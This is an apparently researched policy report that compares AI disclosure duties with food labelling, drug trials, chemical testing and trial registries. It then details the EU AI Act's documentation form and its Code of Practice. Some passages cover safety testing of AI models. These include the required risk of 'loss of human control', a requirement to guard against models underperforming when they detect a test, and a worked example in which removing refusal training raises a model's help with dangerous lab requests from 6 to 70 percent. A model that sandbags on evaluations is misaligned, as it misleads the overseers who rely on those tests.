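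AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect California to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure could cost a developer far more if it helped copyright owners sue. OpenAI and Google responded to the law with short, general statements, and Google's statement covered services from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets.

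Their comparison with food is strongest here, though it is too pessimistic. They note that FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, that consumers have no federal right to sue, and that FDA found in 1994 that 48 percent of products misstated vitamins A and C. They do not mention that labels were much more accurate overall in FDA's checks that year, and more accurate still for fat. They also agree with the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling that food law does not provide the transparency it seems to promise. Yet food makers removed trans fat under a system with very few laboratory checks.

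The good accuracy figures are old, however, and come from the agency that ran the programme. GAO reported that FDA's limited sampling between 2000 and 2006 found high error rates for certain nutrients. A competitor or newspaper can also check a food label by buying the product and sending it to a laboratory. Training-data summaries lack this safeguard because nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what data went into it. Weak government enforcement therefore matters more for AI than for food.

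Even accurate disclosures may change nothing if readers cannot understand them or have no better product to choose. Shen and colleagues illustrate the first problem with American home loans, which come with 50 different disclosure forms, and the second with large models, most of which learn from much the same internet text. Companies may also respond in ways regulators did not want. When the United States required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products began to list it, because a maker was less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Shen and colleagues also cite an Associated Press story whose headline refers to sesame in more foods, not just on more labels. For people with the allergy, that is the opposite of what happened with trans fat.

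The trans fat and sesame cases suggest that producers respond to a label in the cheapest way available. Removing trans fat was affordable and let producers print a better number. If AI documentation included an entry for "tested for biological risk", a developer could likewise run a serious test or a trivial one and fill in the same entry.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A calorie figure is meaningful because chemists agree on how to measure it and because boxes of the same cereal have nearly the same contents. AI risk has no agreed unit or equivalent of a serving. In the earlier example of a model that gave usable help with 18 of 300 dangerous laboratory requests, the 6 percent figure is based on one attempt per request. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 46 percent chance of getting help at least once. The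 result would also change if the testers switched off the safeguards, gave the model web access or used a stricter definition of "usable".

The food label's tolerances would not transfer easily either. With only 300 requests, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4 and 9 percent because of chance alone, whereas FDA's 120 percent limit would allow nothing above 7.2 percent. More requests would narrow that range but would not show whether the requests resembled those of a real attacker.

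An AI model is also a less stable product than food. The FDA can define a lot as one day's production of one food in one size and style. A developer can retrain a model, change its instructions or adjust its filters after release, and a downstream provider can connect it to new tools. A figure measured before release may soon no longer describe the system in use.

Supporters of an AI label can reply that food labels also began with these problems unsolved. The panel reached nearly every package two decades after the first rules, and regulators had to write reference amounts for foods from bread to maraschino cherries. They put vitamin A on the label even though its measurement was still so unsettled in 1996 that almost half the figures failed. On this view, a mandatory form creates demand for standards, and regulators who wait for perfect tests will never introduce one.

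The reply is persuasive for things that developers already know how to count, such as how often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly, but less persuasive for danger. Chemists who disagreed about vitamin A were trying to measure the same substance, while AI researchers still disagree about what a test of a model's tendency to deceive should measure. Until they agree, a regulator who wants a line for deception on the form can demand a number, and developers will choose an easy test to produce one. Or it can accept "not tested", which at least warns readers but leaves the developer free not to test. Food law never allowed that answer for fat, and drug law goes further by requiring tests before a product can be sold.

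## Drugs and chemicals: labels that rest on required tests

An American drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until it has tested the drug on people and the FDA has reviewed the results. The label summarises those trials, so a maker that refused to look for side effects could not get a label or sell the drug. By contrast, for most of the history of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, companies had to report dangers they knew about in industrial chemicals but seldom had to look for any.

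In 1984 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compared how well different kinds of substance had been tested. Existing tests allowed a complete assessment of health hazards for about 18 percent of drugs and their inactive ingredients, the highest share of any group, and for zero percent of commercial chemicals. Legal testing requirements were probably not the only cause of this difference, since people take drugs on purpose and doctors watch the effects. The low figure for drugs also suggests that a duty to test can leave many hazards unexamined.

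### The trials behind a drug label

Before the first trial in people, a company must send the FDA its animal and toxicity data and its study plan. Trials then usually run in three phases, which *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly as follows.

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | About 70 percent |
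| 2 | Several hundred patients | See whether the drug works | A quarter to a third |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Confirm the effect, monitor side effects, compare with existing treatments | Half to two-thirds |

About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. A drug's maker must give the FDA all the relevant trial data, although approval alone does not require the maker to publish them. The FDA then approves the wording of the label, which covers the drug's uses, doses, warnings, side effects and main trials. Doctors therefore read a summary that a regulator has compared with the trial data, an assurance that readers of a voluntary model card do not have.

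FDA also lets companies leave some questions about safety or effectiveness until after approval, so that patients get new products sooner. But a company that is already selling its product has less reason to finish the remaining studies quickly. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found from the agency's records that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* summarises a more favourable study, which found that companies had completed such work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs for which it was set at approval. Both findings can be true, because a study that finishes years late still counts as complete.

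### Chemicals: a duty to report without a duty to look

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical to disclose known hazards. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The only exception is for a company that knows EPA already has adequate information. A company with no studies can comply without submitting anything.

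A company that has a study takes on a legal risk. An EPA judge fined Elementis, a chromium producer, $2,571,800 for not reporting an epidemiological study. The agency's appeals board reversed the decision in March 2015, according to Bell's *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision*, but Elementis would have had no case to fight if it had never obtained the study.

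The legal scholar Wendy Wagner had described this incentive a decade earlier in *Commons Ignorance* (2004), which argued that environmental law did not require companies to assess the harm they might cause and penalised them with more regulation if they did. When the stakes are high, Wagner added, companies resist producing incriminating information and spend money discrediting public research. Lawsuits strengthen the incentive, because people who sue over a harmful chemical generally have to prove that it caused their injury, which is difficult if nobody has studied the chemical.

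EPA could order tests only after making formal findings about a chemical's risk or its production and exposure, and it often needed data to make those findings. GAO reported in 2005 that the law generally placed the cost and delay of obtaining data on EPA rather than on the companies. When EPA began reviewing chemicals under TSCA in 1979, 62,000 were in commerce. By 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006).

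In 1998 EPA counted how many of the most widely used chemicals had publicly available basic hazard data. It found no toxicity information for 43 percent and a full basic set for only 7 percent, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps*. The count fits Wagner's argument but does not prove it, because some companies may have had unpublished results and others may have skipped tests simply to save money.

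EPA responded that year with a voluntary scheme, the High Production Volume Challenge. It covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in quantities of at least a million pounds a year (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012). A company that sponsored a chemical first gathered existing studies and compared them with an internationally agreed list of basic data. It then published a plan for filling the gaps, so that outsiders could point out studies it had missed and prevent unnecessary tests.

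Companies soon volunteered to cover more than 1,100 chemicals, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. The campaign group had publicized the problem in 1997 in *Toxic Ignorance*. Publicity can therefore prompt firms to produce data the law does not require, at least if regulators specify what is missing. But the scheme was still unfinished more than two and a half years after its 2004 deadline for final data. Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* attributes some of the scheme's problems to its being voluntary, which left EPA with little recourse against companies that submitted data late, submitted poor data or did not take part.

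### "No data, no market"

In 2007 the European Union put the burden of providing data on companies through REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Under the rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration file must cover a set list of properties, which grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For a low-volume chemical, the list includes basic properties such as skin irritation. In the highest band, it can extend to long animal studies of effects on reproduction. Companies that register the same substance share data and costs.

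REACH lets a company rely on older studies, computer predictions or results for a similar substance instead of a new experiment if it can justify the substitution. This saves money and animals, but it also gives a company that expects a bad result a way to avoid the test.

ECHA checks that every file is complete but examines the science in only some of them. These closer examinations, and reviews by German government agencies, found many files that lacked required data or gave weak reasons for omitting a test. ECHA often picks files it already suspects, so the failure rate in its checks does not apply to all files. Even so, a registration number shows only that a company has submitted a file, whereas an FDA approval means the regulator has reviewed the evidence and judged the drug fit for sale.

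The United States moved partway towards the European approach in 2016, when Congress amended TSCA. EPA can now order tests it needs to assess a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also rule on the risk of each new chemical before the maker can sell it. Congress left section 8(e) in force but did not adopt a minimum set of tests for every chemical, so the amount of testing still depends on how often EPA uses its powers.

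### Registers of clinical trials

Drug companies also run trials that no regulator requires, for example to support a new use for a drug already on sale. If a company ran five such trials and published only the two that went well, doctors would get a false picture even if both papers were accurate. A trial registry addresses this by listing each trial before anyone knows the result.

In 1997, Congress first required some clinical trials to be registered, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registrations jumped in 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse papers on trials that had not been registered at the start. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 extended the requirement to most trials beyond Phase 1 of products that FDA regulates. It also required summary results to be posted, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the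 main outcome. The Final Rule, a regulation in force since January 2017, clarified which trials the law covers and extended results reporting to drugs that FDA has never approved. Fines for violations can exceed $10,000 a day.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify as due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 percent) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8 percent) had reported at all. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 percent. The researchers estimated that FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no record that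 it had imposed any. An FDA analyst told them that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance.

More recent evidence shows an increase in reporting. Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of company-run Phase 2 trials with results reported two years after completion rose from 68 percent for trials completed in 2010 to 2016 to 78 percent for those completed in 2017 to 2019. Reporting rose from 60 to 75 percent for unsuccessful trials and from 85 to 92 percent for successful ones. Many companies reported just as the one-year deadline arrived, which suggests that they were responding to the rule. FDA now also sends noncompliance letters. Two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, received them in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

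**Positive results.** The best-known comparison of trials with and without registration uses large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 of these trials, which tested drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

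All of the later trials had been registered in advance, but none of the earlier ones had been. Registration commits researchers to a main outcome before they see the data, so they cannot measure ten things and present the one that improved as the main result. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

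Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, and their design could not show that it did. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Only 7 of the 30 earlier papers failed to name a main outcome. Even if all 7 reported a benefit, so did 10 of the other 23 (43 percent). Registration can account for the whole drop only if many researchers chose their "main" outcome late without saying so.

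Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Among 169 acupuncture trials in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, 52.7 percent of the registered trials and 55.9 percent of the unregistered ones had significant results, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani found that in drug trials companies had not registered in advance, the number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance, which should not happen if reporting is honest.

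Mandatory reporting of results lets companies learn from each other's trials, and some may slow their own trials to wait for those results. After the Final Rule, the median length of company-run Phase 2 trials rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase 1 trials with a follow-up within a year fell from almost 70 percent to below 50 percent. In cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites, such as hospitals, fell from about 8 to fewer than 4.

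Most of these are before-and-after comparisons, and rising costs could have produced the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for strategic delay. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported more results after 2017 but slowed down much less, if at all. From 2017, but not before, companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but their results were still unreported. Non-commercial sponsors differ from companies in other ways too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

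Here a firm wants the knowledge but hopes that a rival will pay for it, whereas in Polinsky and Shavell's model a firm does not want to know about its own product. Waiting can be useful if it spares patients a trial that was bound to fail. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) argues that companies are more likely to suspend a project after seeing the details of a rival's failed trial, especially if they are short of money. A summary of research by NEOMA Business School describes the result as a preference for relevance over quantity.

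### How a register can deter trials

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models how these rules affect a company's decision to run a trial. Its main case is a drug already on sale, for which further trials are optional. Doctors initially put the probability that the drug is as good as its rival at *q*. A trial costs *K* and reveals the truth with probability *x*; otherwise it is inconclusive. The company can hide a bad result but cannot fake a good one, and its profit rises with doctors' confidence in the drug.

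Without any rules, doctors cannot see whether a trial took place. If they expect one and hear nothing, they suspect a bad result and lower their confidence to:

*q*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *xq*)

With *q* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.8, confidence falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Under a compulsory registry, confidence in an untested drug stays at 0.5, because the absence of an entry proves that the company has no result to hide. A bad or inconclusive trial still lowers confidence, so the company has more reason not to test the drug.

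Suppose profit equals 100 times the square of doctors' confidence, so a rise in confidence adds more profit than an equal fall removes. The table uses the model's formulas to show the most the company would pay to run the trial in this example. A company may choose whether to post to the results database, but it cannot post a false or partial result.

| Rule | Doctors expect a trial and distrust silence | Doctors take silence at face value |
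|---|---|---|
| None, or a voluntary registry | 38.9 | 30 |
| Voluntary results database | 45 | 30 |
| Compulsory registry | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Compulsory registry and voluntary results database | 20 | 20 |

A voluntary registry changes nothing, because a company gains by leaving its trials out. The voluntary database works best when doctors are sceptical. A company can use it to prove that a trial was inconclusive, so doctors conclude that a company that posts nothing has a bad result. This gives companies a strong reason to test. When doctors are trusting, the database has no effect, and society has to choose between more trials with selective reporting and fewer trials with full reporting. Dahm and colleagues lean cautiously towards full reporting, because it brings more information about the least understood drugs.

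The size of the deterrent depends on how profit rises with confidence in the drug. If it rose in a straight line, a registered trial would be worth nothing to the company even if it were free, because the possible gains and losses would cancel out. Dahm and colleagues think the real curve is steeper at the top, since a few very successful drugs earn most of the money. Nobody has measured how many optional trials the registry prevented. The number can't be worked out from the jump in registrations in 2005, because that jump includes trials that companies would previously have run without registering.

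### The same designs for an AI model

Under a rule like REACH's, a developer would have to submit results for a fixed list of tests before release, so it could not avoid a bad result on biological weapons by leaving out the test. The list could grow with the computation used in training or the number of users, as REACH's grows with tonnage. But the regulator would have to write the list, even for traits such as deception that have no agreed test. It would also need staff to read the files and repeat some of the tests. Otherwise developers could fill gaps with results from an earlier model and a paragraph on why the new one is similar. FDA's experience with late studies is a reason to require the most important tests before release.

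In a register of tests begun, a developer would record the model version, questions, scoring method and pass mark before starting each test. This would make it harder to pick favourable results. If a new model is no safer than the last one, and the developer compares them on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the developer published only one result, the register would show that it had also used the other 19 measures.

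Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, patients and ethics committees. An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers, see the score, and then register the "start" of the same test the next morning. A register would be more reliable for tests by external evaluators, who have their own records. A register would also let the developer run no tests, and in Dahm and colleagues' model an empty register makes that choice safer. Regulators could reduce this problem by listing the tests they expect, so that a missing entry would count against the developer.

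A **rule for reporting known hazards**, like section 8(e), would require a developer to tell a regulator promptly if it learned of a serious danger. This is the cheapest of these designs, and it can catch dangers that no planned test covers, such as one that a customer discovers months after release. By itself, it gives a developer little reason to look for dangers and, as Wagner argued for chemicals, some reason not to. Drug law requires companies to report serious unexpected side effects once patients are taking a drug, but it also requires them to run trials before sale and register most of them.

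## The European Union's documentation form and safety report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep a file on each model, made up mostly of facts they already know. Providers of models with systemic risk must also look for dangers before launch. The Act covers both duties in only a few paragraphs, and the Code of Practice turns them into a form, a report and a testing procedure.

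These duties also apply when a provider releases a model only as part of its own product. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its model into its own AI system and offers that system to others has also placed the model on the market.

### The documentation form

Article 53 requires a technical file, information for downstream providers, a public summary of training content and a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Annexes XI and XII set the minimum contents of the first two. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* text lists the model's tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, training process, data, computation and energy use. The institute's *Annex XII* text, which covers the information for downstream providers, leaves out design choices, computation and energy use,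 and adds practical matters such as how the model interacts with other software.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* combines the two lists and marks which entries are for downstream providers, the AI Office and national authorities. Downstream providers should get their entries without asking. The AI Office must request the entries it wants, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Oliver and Bommasani led, lets signatories fill in the form or record the same information in another way.

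| Part of the form | What downstream providers get unasked | What only authorities can get, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Proof that the model is authentic |
| Properties | Architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, size of the model within a range | Main design choices, more precise number of parameters |
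| Distribution | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, extras such as code | Links to each EU sales channel, the licence itself |
| Use | Usage policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, what the training optimises for, reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types, broad sources, methods of cleaning and processing | Amount, subject matter, how the provider obtained it, checks for illegal content and bias |
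| Computation and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation, energy, computation needed to run a sample task |

The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, with individual answers ranging from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. Most numerical entries are also short, and some recipients get less precise figures than others. For a model with 73 billion parameters, the AI Office would see 7.3 × 10¹⁰, while national authorities and downstream providers would see only a range of 50 to 100 billion. Only the AI Office can get the more precise figures for the amount of data, the training time and the computation. National authorities get rougher figures for these, and downstream providers get none. Only downstream providers receive the entries on required hardware and software and on the technical means of integration.

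The AI Office has to request the information in a model's form. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the entries the Office strictly needs at the time. The Office must keep the answers confidential. Signatories update the form when its contents become outdated and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. A company that modifies someone else's model and so becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

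Signatories do not have to publish any of the form's entries, but they must publish contact details for requests. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some of the entries.

### What the form leaves out about tests

The form has no entry for test results. The word "testing" appears only in the entries on data, where it refers to examples a developer holds back from training to measure the finished model. A provider could state how many such examples it used, where they came from and how it cleaned them, without recording the model's score.

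Article 53 of the Act seems to require more than the form, because in the European Commission's text the technical file includes the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". But Annex XI mentions evaluation results only in its second section, which applies to models with systemic risk. The form follows the first section, and the Code covers the second in its safety chapter.

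The article explicitly mentions evaluation results and describes the annex as a minimum, which suggests that a completed form is not enough. A provider of an ordinary model could still argue that the annex defines what the file must contain, and that the form is therefore sufficient. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a cautious provider would attach its evaluation results to the form.

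Downstream providers can also ask about tests in another way. For example, a software company might build an assistant for hospital receptionists on someone else's model. The form covers how much text the model can take in and which uses the provider forbids, but not how often the model's answers include invented medical facts. If the company needs that information to understand the model's limits for its product, a signatory must normally answer within 14 days, though it may protect trade secrets and cannot supply an error rate it never measured.

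The form is unlikely to discourage testing in the way that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. A developer knows its model's architecture and licence whether or not it wants to report them, and it has to count parameters and computation for its own purposes. Energy use is harder to know, since the figures may belong to a company that rents out the computers. In that case the developer can enter "N/A" if it lists the information it lacks. Regulators could also accept "N/A" for safety tests and require a developer with no result to explain why.

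The EU may not need a new law to require test results for every general-purpose model. Article 53 empowers the Commission to amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could try to add test results to the list.

### Tests that the Code requires

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk: they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers against cyberattack, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article sets no date for the first evaluation. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says providers should carry out the necessary evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, using internal or independent testers as appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no separate duty, so the practical detail comes from the Code.

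Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's text for these models, each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework. This is the EU's counterpart to a frontier AI framework. It sets out how the company will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Before each new model goes on the market, the signatory must carry out a full assessment that covers at least four risks:

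- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Like REACH's list of chemical properties, the four fixed risks stop a company from leaving out a subject because it expects bad results. But REACH is more specific about what a company must measure, while the Code lets the developer choose the test for each risk.

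It does set standards for that choice. Tests must be at least state of the art, with results that others can reproduce. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or further training. They must also guard against the model underperforming because it detects a test, and must attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

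These standards address the weakness that DeMarzo and colleagues found in markets where sellers choose their own tests. A short biology quiz would satisfy a rule that required only "a test for biological risk", but it should fail the Code's standard because it would not show what the model could do for a determined attacker with tools.

**Time and access.** A test can also be weak because the testers had too little time or a version of the model that refused to answer. The Code therefore requires adequate time, staff, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods, including the time to design or adapt a test, fix faults in it, run it and analyse the results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the testing organisation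 METR for laboratory staff, describes the 20 days as a recommendation. A signatory that allowed ten days would not automatically break the Code, but it would have to defend that period as adequate.

The same conditions apply to external evaluators. A signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test a new model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One applies if the signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

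The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
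3. It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies for the exemption does not have to pay for outside tests, give independent evaluators access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The exemption could cover, for example, a smaller and cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined. The developer must still run the short benchmarks and send the AI Office the report, which must include an explanation of why the model qualifies.

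The risk resembles the one in REACH, where a company can submit results for a similar chemical instead of running a new experiment. Short benchmarks may miss a change that a longer test would have found. A developer might also try to build a chain of exempt models, each slightly more capable than the last. The Code makes this difficult because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable. Models on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as reference models without having completed that assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think their risks unacceptable. But the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so these older models are of little help to a developer with a new flagship model.

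A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. These requirements go well beyond disclosure, but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and no regulator has to approve the model before launch.

### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report is how the AI Office learns of all this. Its main parts are:

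- **The model.** Its abilities, training, versions and uses, together with the rules it should follow and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.
- **The decision.** Why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and whether outsiders influenced it.
- **The tests.** All results relevant to systemic risk, how the testers obtained and scored them, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
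- **The safeguards.** What the company has done to make the model safe and secure, and the limits of those measures.
- **Outside findings.** Available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.
- **The future.** How the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the wider outlook for risk, such as a new way to make models more capable.

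The report must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. Without that comparison, a reader could not tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it and usually refuses to share it.

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must cover the decision and the outlook for risk, but not the detailed test results. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the regulator saw those results. The signatory must still finish the assessment before launch.

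Signatories must update the report when something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or better test methods. If they plan a change to the model that would seriously undermine that case, they must reassess the model and update the report before releasing the change. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, they are about to release a better one, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

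The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The signatory must also keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years and provide them to the AI Office on request.

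A signatory must send a first report of a serious incident within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports can reveal dangers that testers missed, as can reports under section 8(e) of the American chemicals law.

### One model from training to its first update

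The developer in the earlier example tested its model with 300 requests for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 18 of the answers (6 percent) were usable. The table shows one schedule that would meet the Code's deadlines, assuming the developer has signed the Code and its model carries systemic risk.

| Time | What the developer does | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks before launch | Notifies the Commission about the model | The Commission knows that the model is coming |
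| By 16 weeks before | Confirms its Framework | The AI Office gets the full Framework within five business days |
| During development | Runs short, often automated tests at points chosen in advance | Nothing, unless the AI Office asks for records |
| 10 weeks before | Opens a four-week public call for external evaluators | Possible evaluators learn of the work |
| 6 weeks before | Starts four weeks of internal and external tests | External evaluators see their own results |
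| 2 weeks before | Decides whether the risk is acceptable, makes repairs and tests again | Nothing yet |
| Launch | Sends the Model Report and releases the model | The AI Office sees the test results, and downstream providers get their entries from the form |
| 6 months after | Reassesses the model and updates the report | The AI Office sees what has changed |

During the four weeks of tests, the evaluators also try a version of the model without refusal training. It gives usable help with 210 of the 300 requests, or 70 percent. The model evidently has the dangerous knowledge, and only the safeguards keep the rate down to 6 percent. Under its Framework, the developer can release such a model only if the safeguards are very reliable, so it adds a stronger filter and repeats the test. The rate falls to 3 in 300, or 1 percent.

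With only 300 requests, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent by chance alone. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for such uncertainty, so the developer should judge the risk as if the filter were weaker than it looks. Outside attackers may also find methods that the evaluators did not try.

The Model Report would give the AI Office the 70 percent and 1 percent results. It should probably also include the original 6 percent, which helps to explain how much the model depends on its new filter. The random examples let officials judge what the testers counted as usable, but five is a small sample. If the developer drew them from the first test, there would be a 73 percent chance that none showed the model giving usable help. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for more examples and requires the developer to include any exchange that is especially important for understanding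 the risk.

A hospital software company that built on this model would not find any of these figures in its part of the form. The public might read in a summary that the developer had tested for biological risk and found it acceptable with safeguards.

If the developer had skipped the test, it would have broken its commitments under the Code and probably its duty under Article 55. A duty only to disclose would have allowed it to skip the test. The AI Office would still have to notice the omission, but that is easier when a report must cover four named risks than when it has no fixed list.

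### Dates, fines and signatories

The duties in both tiers have applied since August 2, 2025 to models that go on the market after that date. For older models, they apply from August 2, 2027. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers, such as demands for information, access to models or recalls, until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. During that first year, the AI Office also promised some patience with companies that had signed the Code but not yet put all of it into practice, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

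The European Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, the grounds for a fine include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The Commission can therefore test a model itself. It must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but companies that sign the Code can still be fined.

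Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews also reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path". According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", and no Chinese company was among the first signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's later list.

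The Act binds all these companies whether or not they sign the Code. Those that don't sign give up the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) points out. They must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

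In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. It postpones many of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It does not change the documentation duty for general-purpose models. The Commission's updated text highlights every passage the regulation changed, and it highlights nothing in Article 53 or the article on fines.

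Under the amendment, the AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office can therefore see a developer's Model Report and also supervise the chatbot that runs on the model.

### Objections and the drafters' answers

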